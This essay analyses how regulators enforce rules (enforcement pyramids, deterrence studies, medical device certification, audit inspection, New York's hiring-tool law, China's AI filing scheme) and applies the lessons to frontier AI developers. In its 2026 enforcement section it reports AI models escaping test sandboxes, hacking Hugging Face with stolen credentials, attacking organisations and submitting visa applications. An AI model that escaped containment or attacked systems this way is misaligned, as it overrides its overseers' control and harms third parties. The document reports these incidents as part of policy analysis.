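In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an order for using enforcement tools. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally revocation. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if the company doesn't cooperate and moves back down when it does. The lower layers are wider because the regulator expects to use them more often.

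Some companies break rules by mistake and will correct the problem when asked, while others have calculated that the violation is profitable. A regulator that starts with a fine may antagonise the first group, but the second will exploit a regulator that only ever persuades. The regulator usually cannot tell in advance which group a company belongs to, but the company's response to a mild request gives some evidence.

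Asking licensees to comply before penalising them also saves work. Suppose auditors find 20 licensees in breach, of which 16 will comply when asked and four will refuse. A request takes the authority two days and a penalty case takes 100. Asking all 20 first and then penalising the four takes 20 × 2 + 4 × 100 = 440 days, while 20 penalty cases would take 2,000. This saving depends on the threat of a penalty, since some of the 16 would probably refuse too if they knew they would not be penalised.

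But the four holdouts stay in breach during the early steps. That may be tolerable when the fault is an incomplete risk register, but it is much worse when a company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, because no later sanction can recall the copies. In *Restorative Justice and Responsive Regulation* (2002), Braithwaite argued that regulators should normally try dialogue first, even when a nuclear plant's breaches endanger thousands of lives, but he called this a presumption that strong reasons can override. An imminent and irreversible release seems to be such a reason. The regulator could still talk to the developer after stopping the release.

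Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, the government approves them and breaking them is an offence. Illinois has adopted much of this for frontier developers, but does not require the government to approve the rules.

### How one sanction affects other companies

A regulator with many licensees can punish only a few of them, so it matters a lot whether those punishments affect how the others behave. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied this in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), using water pollution records from 217 American pulp and paper mills in 23 states. They compared each mill's violations with recent fines against that mill and against other mills in the same state.

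One additional fine was followed by a fall of about two thirds in the state's violation rate over the next year. For example, if 3% of readings would otherwise have broken the limit, about 1% would after the fine. Nearly all of the effect came from mills that had not been fined. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation, because a fine shows other mills that the regulator is willing to punish. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

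These results are observational, and a state that imposed a fine may have become stricter in other ways at the same time, which would exaggerate the effect of the fine. The mills also reported their own discharges, so some may have responded by changing their reports. But the general result is plausible, and it suggests that judging a fine only by what the punished company does next will underestimate its value.

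Publicity can have a similar effect. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied press releases from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which began in 2009 to publicise workplaces with large penalties for safety violations. Its regional offices generally issued a release if the penalty reached a cutoff, such as $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff should otherwise be similar, so Johnson could compare what happened near each.

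A press release led other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres to commit 73% fewer violations. Johnson calculated that the agency would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement. He also found signs that employers feared their workers' reaction to bad publicity. The method is stronger than a simple comparison of publicised and unpublicised firms, but it measures only the effect of releases about penalties near the cutoff. The figure of 210 also depends on an estimate of how much an ordinary inspection deters other employers, and would be too high if that estimate is too low.

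Shimshack and Ward found no effect from sanctions without a fine, while Johnson found a large effect from publicity. But the publicity in Johnson's study came with a substantial penalty and reached local newspapers, whereas a paper mill's competitors might never hear about a formal notice sent to it.

Publicity would probably not work as well on frontier developers, because journalists already cover them closely and another press release would add little. A published finding that a company had skipped a promised test might still matter to its researchers, who could easily find work at a competitor. Smaller AI companies look more like the workplaces in Johnson's study, since their customers and rivals may not otherwise hear about a violation.

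### Penalties that rise with repeated violations

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer, 2020) examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency escalates enforcement against air polluters. The agency classes the worst and most persistent as "high priority violators", who face closer scrutiny and larger fines until they resolve their violations. This resembles the watch list in Harrington's model.

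The researchers used records of inspections, violations, fines and investments at American industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. They built a model in which each plant decides every quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment, taking into account how the regulator will treat it later. They used the plants' past decisions to estimate the plants' costs, then simulated a regulator that ignores a plant's history when it sets a fine. In the simulation, with total fines unchanged, pollution damage was 164% higher.

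Escalation works in the model because it reserves heavy fines for plants that do not act. A plant with a first violation can avoid them by investing promptly. If every violation carried the same fine, many plants that would have fixed the problem anyway would pay more, and persistent offenders would pay less.

The 164% comes from simulating a regulator that nobody has observed, so it depends on how accurate the model is. The model assumes that plants look ahead and understand how the agency treats repeat offenders, which is probably true of large companies with lawyers. The estimate also concerns a problem that a plant can fix by buying equipment, while an AI developer may have violated a standard because nobody knows how to make its model reliably safe. Higher fines would then give the developer a reason to delay the release without helping it make the model safe.

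Escalation also depends on linking violations. An AI developer might argue that a fault in its new model is unrelated to last year's fault in a different one. A shared standard could rule out this argument by recording violations against the company and its safety procedures rather than against each model.

### When nobody believes the worst threat

Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator with only one drastic sanction will seldom dare to use it.

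This is a particular problem for AI because so many customers build their work around one model. After the US government's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 for all its customers, the law firm Steptoe advised firms in *The Weekly Inference* not to let anything critical depend on a single tool. Many customers will have ignored such advice, including some hospitals and government agencies. An authority that is considering withdrawing a model therefore has to weigh the danger from the model against the harm to people who never broke a rule.

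Suppose a violation is worth $10 million to a developer and losing permission to operate would cost it $2 billion. If the developer thinks there is only a 1 in 400 chance that the authority would revoke permission, the expected loss is $5 million and the violation still pays. A three-month ban on new releases might cost only $100 million, but if the developer puts the chance of a ban at 1 in 4, the expected loss is $25 million. The milder sanction then deters the violation because the developer considers it much more likely to be imposed.

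A ban on new releases is a more believable threat because existing customers keep the models they already use. An authority could also restrict one dangerous capability, such as finding weaknesses in software, and leave the rest of the model available. It could freeze sales to new customers, or announce that a model will be withdrawn in six months. Advance notice gives customers time to switch, but it does not help if the model is dangerous today.

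Some intermediate sanctions change how a company is run. The AI Act lets the Commission accept a developer's offer to reduce a systemic risk and make that promise legally binding. An authority might also require a resident monitor, more frequent audits at the company's expense or outside approval for each release. A developer competing closely with others could lose more from waiting for approval than from any fine.

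The FTC has long used orders of this kind because it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it negotiates an order and seeks penalties if the company later breaks it. Its 2012 order against Facebook required outside assessments of the company's privacy programme for 20 years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. But the accounting firm PwC had judged the privacy controls effective for a period in which Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. Ordering audits is therefore a weak sanction if the auditors are not good at finding problems.

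### Official steps against AI developers by December 2026

By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine against a general-purpose AI developer under an AI safety law. Most official steps were still near the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, although the US government had briefly gone close to the top.

| 2026 | Authority | Step | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US Commerce Department | Licence requirement for foreign access to two models | Anthropic |
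| August | European Commission | First information requests under the AI Act | Advanced developers and more than 30 other AI companies |
| Late September | California Attorney General | Subpoena | OpenAI |
| 30 September | FTC | Investigation becomes public | OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| 14 October | Eight state attorneys general | Separate lawsuits over ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| October | FTC | Subpoenas | OpenAI, Anthropic |
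| October and November | European Commission | Questions about security incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 16 November | California Attorney General | Lawsuit over safeguards | OpenAI |

The Commerce Department's order, which took effect the same day, was an export control, not a sanction under a safety standard. Because the government lifted it within three weeks, other developers could conclude either that officials will force a model offline or that they will soon relent.

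Many of the later steps followed an incident in July. OpenAI's models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

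#### The European Commission

The Commission first used its enforcement powers within a month of gaining them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). One set of questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. Companies that had cooperated did not get this second set, which is how the pyramid is supposed to work.

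Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could suggest that answering was optional. Mondaq explains that answering is optional for simple requests about certain AI systems. But requests to providers of general-purpose models come under Article 91, so the providers must supply the information, and they risk a fine if their answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

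In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026), and on 6 November it sent them further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A penalty for failing to report incidents cannot make a company report one it has not noticed.

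Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the European Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Some legal experts say it applies only to models already on the market, not to those in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If the companies dispute this in court, the first case could take years and deal more with jurisdiction than with safety.

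Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind their letter, argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The paper-mill study partly supports her, because it found that a fine works mainly by changing what other companies expect. But losing a hasty case in court would also change those expectations, so the Commission has reason to choose its first case carefully.

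Politics may affect enforcement as much as law does. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Developers may therefore doubt that the Commission would restrict a leading American model. A later open letter asked EU leaders to support the full range of sanctions, up to removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about themselves (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

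#### American federal agencies

The FTC's investigation became public one day after technology executives signed the White House Accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). In October the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information but does not mean the company has broken the law.

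That month, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force also told all AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents. It called this an obligation but named no penalties in its statement (Aydogan, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, 2026). The order came after Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form.

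Companies that signed the Accord have since promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want the committee that will assess compliance to meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). These deadlines make the Accord easier to check, though missing them would still carry no penalty.

#### State lawsuits

The states have asked courts for stronger measures. Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted the injunction, an audit would become a condition for developing a model, which even Illinois does not require.

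California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It relies on public nuisance law and a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices. Giving up those profits would remove the gain from a violation, but the court would have to work out how much of OpenAI's income came from careless testing.

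These laws are much older than the state's requirements for frontier developers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had alleged in September that OpenAI also broke those newer requirements by failing to publish promised risk assessments (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Broad older laws let a state act before anyone has settled the details of a safety standard, but they give other developers less guidance on how to comply.

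In the eight lawsuits of 14 October, the states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT.

OpenAI replied to California that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Kleiman's work on concentrated enforcement suggests that singling out one company can be sensible when an authority has few lawyers. This deters other companies only if they expect to be next. If they instead conclude that OpenAI is in court because it published so much about its failures, they may publish less.

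## Four schemes with many licensees

The official steps against AI developers are too recent to show how a scheme performs over many years with hundreds of licensees. Europe's certification of medical devices and America's inspection of company auditors have much longer records. The schemes in New York City and China are younger but already cover AI products.

| Scheme | Standard | Licensees | Who checks | How often |
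|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | Manufacturers with about 18,000 certificates | 52 private notified bodies | Every year, plus an unannounced visit at least every five years |
| US auditors of listed companies | Auditing standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Roughly 1,500 registered audit firms, many without listed clients | The PCAOB | Every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients, at least every three years for others |
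| Hiring tools in New York City | Local Law 144 | Unknown, because employers do not register | An auditor hired by the employer or the tool's vendor | Every year |
| Generative AI services in China | GB/T 45654-2025 | 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications | The provider, then the internet regulator | Before launch, with new tests by the provider after important updates |

### Breast implants and the announced audit

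In the EU, a manufacturer generally needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell a medical device riskier than a simple bandage. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

PIP's approved design specified medical-grade silicone gel, but from about 2001 the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Before the auditors came, staff hid the industrial silicone and prepared records that mentioned only the approved gel. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, around 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's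 founder to four years in prison.

TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system but did not test the gel. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The firm maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

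The eight clean audits all missed the industrial silicone for the same reason, so they are weaker evidence of compliance than they may appear. A ninth audit of the same kind would probably have missed it too.

In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years. It also recommended that at least two auditors spend at least a day on each visit and compare recently made devices with the approved design. The 2017 regulation makes unannounced visits compulsory but allows up to five years between them. It also requires notified bodies to test samples from production and to keep their schedule of visits secret from manufacturers.

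Under this rule, PIP would have had at least one unannounced visit during the nine years of its fraud. An unannounced visit might still have missed the fraud, because a drum labelled as medical silicone can contain something else. The auditors would have needed to test the gel or compare PIP's purchases with the number of implants it made.

An auditor of an AI developer could make similar comparisons, checking whether the model customers use is the one the auditor tested and whether the developer's bills for computing power roughly match the training runs it has declared. Neither check requires the auditor to judge how dangerous the model is.

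### The shortage of certification capacity

The 2017 regulation also required manufacturers to have existing devices recertified under stricter rules. *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022) reports that more than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire by the end of 2024, and that notified bodies had more than four unfinished applications for every one they had completed.

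In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device. Manufacturers generally had to apply by 26 May 2024 to qualify for the extension. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) recorded 5,563 new applications between February and June 2024, the largest increase between any two of its surveys.

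| Data up to | Notified bodies | Device applications | Device certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The counts of applications and certificates are running totals. The number of notified bodies includes one that assessed only diagnostic tests in 2026. Diagnostic tests, such as blood tests, have their own regulation, and 19 bodies had received 3,723 applications and issued about 2,300 certificates for them by February 2026.

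The difference of nearly 15,000 between device applications and certificates does not show how many applications are waiting for a decision. The application total includes 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, as well as applications that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused. One application can also lead to several certificates.

Certification is still slow. Of the notified bodies that had issued a new quality-system certificate, 62% said the process took 13 to 18 months after the contract was signed. When the certificate also covered the product, 41% said it took more than 18 months. A developer that releases a new model every few months could receive a certificate for a model it had already replaced.

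A lack of auditors explains only part of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies for devices said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. They cited their own lack of resources 30 times as a reason for refusing applications, compared with 131 times for incomplete applications and 156 times for devices outside their authorised field. These figures leave out manufacturers that gave up before they applied. In an earlier edition of the survey, summarised in IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, manufacturers accounted for 58% of the process time and notified bodies for 42%.

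By 2025, some notified bodies had too little work. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that they reduced their staff as the workload fell. Totals in the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) from Team-NB, an association that includes 41 of the bodies, imply that its members issued about 4,270 device certificates in 2025, down from 4,810 in 2024.

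The extension is a likely reason, since manufacturers with deadlines in 2027 or 2028 have less need to hurry. If many wait, the notified bodies could be short of staff again just before those deadlines. Some notified bodies will also have more work under the AI Act, because they will assess AI inside medical devices.

### Inspecting the auditors of listed companies

American accounting firms used to review each other's work. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress decided this was not enough for auditors of listed companies, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects the firms that use them and punishes violations. Like an accreditation body, it checks the auditors rather than their clients. But fees on listed companies and brokers fund it, and an audit firm cannot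 switch to a more lenient inspector.

An audit firm's inspection schedule depends on how many listed companies it audits. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, firms with more than 100 such clients are inspected every year, and firms with fewer every three years. A small firm therefore has about a one in three chance of being inspected in any given year.

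Inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits, most chosen because they seem risky and a few at random. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report, which covers audits where the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that such a finding does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are materially wrong.

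Inspectors found these deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they reviewed in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The 2025 rate was 5% at Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% at KPMG. At the next two firms, it was 34% (BDO) and 33% (Grant Thornton).

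Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reported problems in about half of the audits inspected at eight mid-sized firms in 2024. Across all firms, the rate was 39%, down from nearly half the year before. The PCAOB expected the rate at the eight firms to stay level while the largest firms improved.

Because inspectors look for risky audits, the rates probably overstate how common deficiencies are among all audits. The rates are also too imprecise to rank firms closely. Inspectors found deficiencies in three of Deloitte's 64 audits and six of PricewaterhouseCoopers' 64. Even if they had chosen all the audits at random, the 95% intervals would run from about 1% to 13% for Deloitte and from 3.5% to 19% for PricewaterhouseCoopers.

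CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the probability of such a large fall in the Big Four's combined rate happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved their audits, or the inspectors may have changed which audits they chose or how they judged them. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the better results came from a mostly reconstituted board and inspection programme.

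The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton suggest that inspectors were still looking for faults. They could still have become more lenient in borderline cases, which might matter more at firms with few serious problems. The PCAOB could test this by giving current inspectors a mix of files from 2023 and 2025, with the dates and earlier grades removed. If they found as many deficiencies in the 2023 files as the original inspectors had, a change in grading would be an unlikely explanation.

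The PCAOB can fine firms, bar individual accountants and revoke a firm's registration. In April 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, a record at the time, after widespread cheating on internal training exams. The threat of publicity also gives firms an incentive to correct mistakes. The board keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months, then publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them to the board's satisfaction. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published additional parts of two earlier reports because of unresolved criticisms.

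The threat of publication gives firms a reason to act quickly, but it also means investors may never learn of a serious weakness that a firm has fixed. For an AI developer, a similar delay might be acceptable for a gap in record-keeping but would be harder to justify for a fault in a model already in use.

Inspectors also have to keep their plans secret. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG in the United States obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB intended to inspect, partly from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. KPMG staff then reviewed the files and altered some before the inspectors arrived. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, fined the firm $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on exams. Developers and evaluators of frontier AI hire from the same small group of specialists, so an inspectorate would need to restrict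 who knows its test questions and dates.

Congress nearly abolished the PCAOB in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have transferred its work to the SEC, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not qualify for the special budget procedure. The PCAOB kept its legal status and was still publishing inspection reports in September 2026. However, Ellis (2026) reports that it had lost its leadership and part of its budget over the previous year, and describes it as "defanged". A government can therefore weaken an inspectorate without changing the law that created it, and the same could happen to the proposed AI equivalent of the PCAOB.

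### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

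The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing even a very poor result. Other laws still forbid discrimination, however, and a candidate's lawyer might use the published figures in court.

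Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A company whose recruiters can easily overrule the software may conclude that it needs no audit.

To examine the early results, Lucas Wright and colleagues asked 155 student investigators to look for audits and notices from 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices about the tools from 13. The researchers used the term "null compliance" because they could not tell how many of the others had broken the law; an employer with no published audit might not use a covered tool.

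The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

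The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases that the city had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If all 17 were real violations, the city's detection probability was about 6%, and it could be higher if some were not.

The city had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Job applicants often did not know that software was screening them, so few could have known to complain. Relying on complaints works better when people can notice the harm, as with a noisy factory.

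The law also gives employers an incentive to stay silent. Publishing an audit reveals that an employer uses the tool and gives critics something to examine, while publishing nothing attracts little attention. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer could owe up to $149,000 after 100 days. That might deter a small company if the city were likely to find the violation, but this was unlikely in the period the Comptroller examined.

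The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city agreed to adopt most of them. DLA Piper warned employers that they might face stricter enforcement as a result. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings as one of three developments that employers using AI in hiring should know about. Neither warning shows that the city now catches more violations.

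One way to measure progress would be to repeat the students' search with the same employers. More published audits would be encouraging, but the increase might only mean that more of the employers use hiring software.

A more direct remedy would be to require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses a covered tool. The city could then check a sample of the declarations against software vendors' client lists, and an employer that falsely answered "no" could no longer claim to have overlooked the law. A scheme for AI developers also needs a complete register, though creating one is easier for a handful of frontier developers than for thousands of companies that use AI.

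### China's filing scheme

Since August 2023, China has required providers of some generative AI services to file them with the government. The requirement covers services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. A company that uses its own model must complete a national filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company whose application simply calls a model that another company has already filed needs only a lighter registration with a local office.

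The national standard for these services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and succeeded TC260-003, a 2024 technical document. The T marks it as formally a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports filing, testing and evaluation. The drafters included Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, along with universities and state research institutes, so some companies helped write the tests for their own products.

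The main numerical tests come from State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

| What the tester checks | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of 31 risks | At least 2,000 questions | At least 1,000 questions checked by people, and at least 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none |
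| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers permitted questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | None | At least 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

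The permitted questions prevent a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. Their topics include China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as age, gender and health. The provider must update its question banks at least once a month.

#### Political content and safety

The list of 31 risks covers very different concerns, and each has a minimum number of questions in the first test.

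| Group | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Harm to other people's rights, including health and privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |

The group on socialist core values includes calls to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the national image, which are matters of political control. But it also includes promoting terrorism, violence and pornography, which many countries restrict for other reasons. Protections against discrimination and dangerous medical advice would fit into most Western safety standards.

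The list does not name help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of control over a model. A tester might fit some of these dangers under terrorism, national security or illegal content, but a provider can meet the minimum numbers without asking any questions about how to make a pathogen. A pass therefore reveals little about the catastrophic risks that American and European laws require frontier developers to assess.

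The standard also covers technical security. Providers must look for hidden backdoors in their models, audit their software for vulnerabilities, watch for malicious inputs and separate the systems that train a model from those that run it. The tester checks most of this by reading documents and records, much as an ISO auditor would.

#### What a 90% pass mark allows

An average score can hide a complete failure in one area. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, in proportion to the number on each risk. A risk with 50 questions in the bank would contribute about 25. A model could answer every question on four such risks badly and still score 90% if it answered all the others well. The separate test of forbidden questions would reveal some of these failures, but requiring a minimum score for each risk would catch them more reliably.

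Scores from different providers are also hard to compare because each provider builds its own question bank. A weak model could score 95% on easy questions while a better one scores 91% on hard ones. Officials could solve this by testing every model with the same secret questions.

The provider carries out the assessment itself or hires an outside institution, and officials then review the application and do some testing of their own. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting large batches of questions to companies' models. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation and had asked its peers for advice. Despite the numerical pass marks, the company evidently still had to guess what officials wanted.

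Leaving most of the testing to providers saves the government a lot of work. The minimum samples require people to judge 1,600 answers for each service, including the tests of forbidden and permitted questions. At one minute per answer, that takes about 3.3 audit-days. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, so repeating these checks alone would have taken about 440 audit-days. A random recheck of one service in ten would have taken about 44 and given providers a reason to report honest scores.

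#### Filed services and unfiled ones

The number of filed services grew from 302 at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, to 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), was 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications on 31 October 2026. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) explains that these are not counts of models or companies.

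The official count includes only successful applications, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests keep many unsafe services off the market or whether nearly every provider eventually passes.

Officials have published more about services that avoided the scheme. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign whose first phase targeted unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* reports that the CAC acted against more than 14,000 websites, applications and AI agents. That is more than six times the number of services and applications on the official lists in October, though many of the 14,000 may have had faults other than a missing filing.

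Some companies had misunderstood the rules. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* describes a company that built a filed model into its own product and assumed that the model's filing covered the product. Local officials disagreed and told the company to correct the omission. It is also unclear whether a company that retrains someone else's model needs filing or registration, because no public rule specifies how much retraining makes it a new model.

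The second phase of the campaign mainly concerned content. By early September, officials had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and applications, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Their published examples range from AI agents that exposed children to pornographic material to accounts that used AI to rewrite classic Chinese novels with lurid plots. Providers that refuse to correct violations face a warning, a fine, removal from app stores or closure. These penalties resemble an enforcement pyramid, but the count of websites and applications combines child protection with control over culture, so it does not measure whether AI became safer.

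Local penalties in 2025 also focused on content and missing filings, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. In June, for example, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a chatbot app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar conversations. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the national standard, doubts how far officials can enforce its stricter requirements while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

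### What the cases share and what they cannot prove

All four schemes depend heavily on material that the licensee supplies. PIP prepared false records, KPMG altered files, New York employers could stay silent and Chinese providers write their own test questions. People outside the regular schemes discovered the problems at PIP and in New York, but only after each scheme had seemed to work for years. A regulator for AI could pay for such outside checks from the start, as the Gujarat researchers did when they had engineering colleges repeat auditors' readings.

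The schemes also report how much work they do rather than how much harm they prevent. Certificates, deficiency rates and completed filings are easy to count, but a rise or fall in any of them can have several causes. For example, if one scheme caught one fraud out of ten and another caught the only fraud that occurred, both would report a single fraud.

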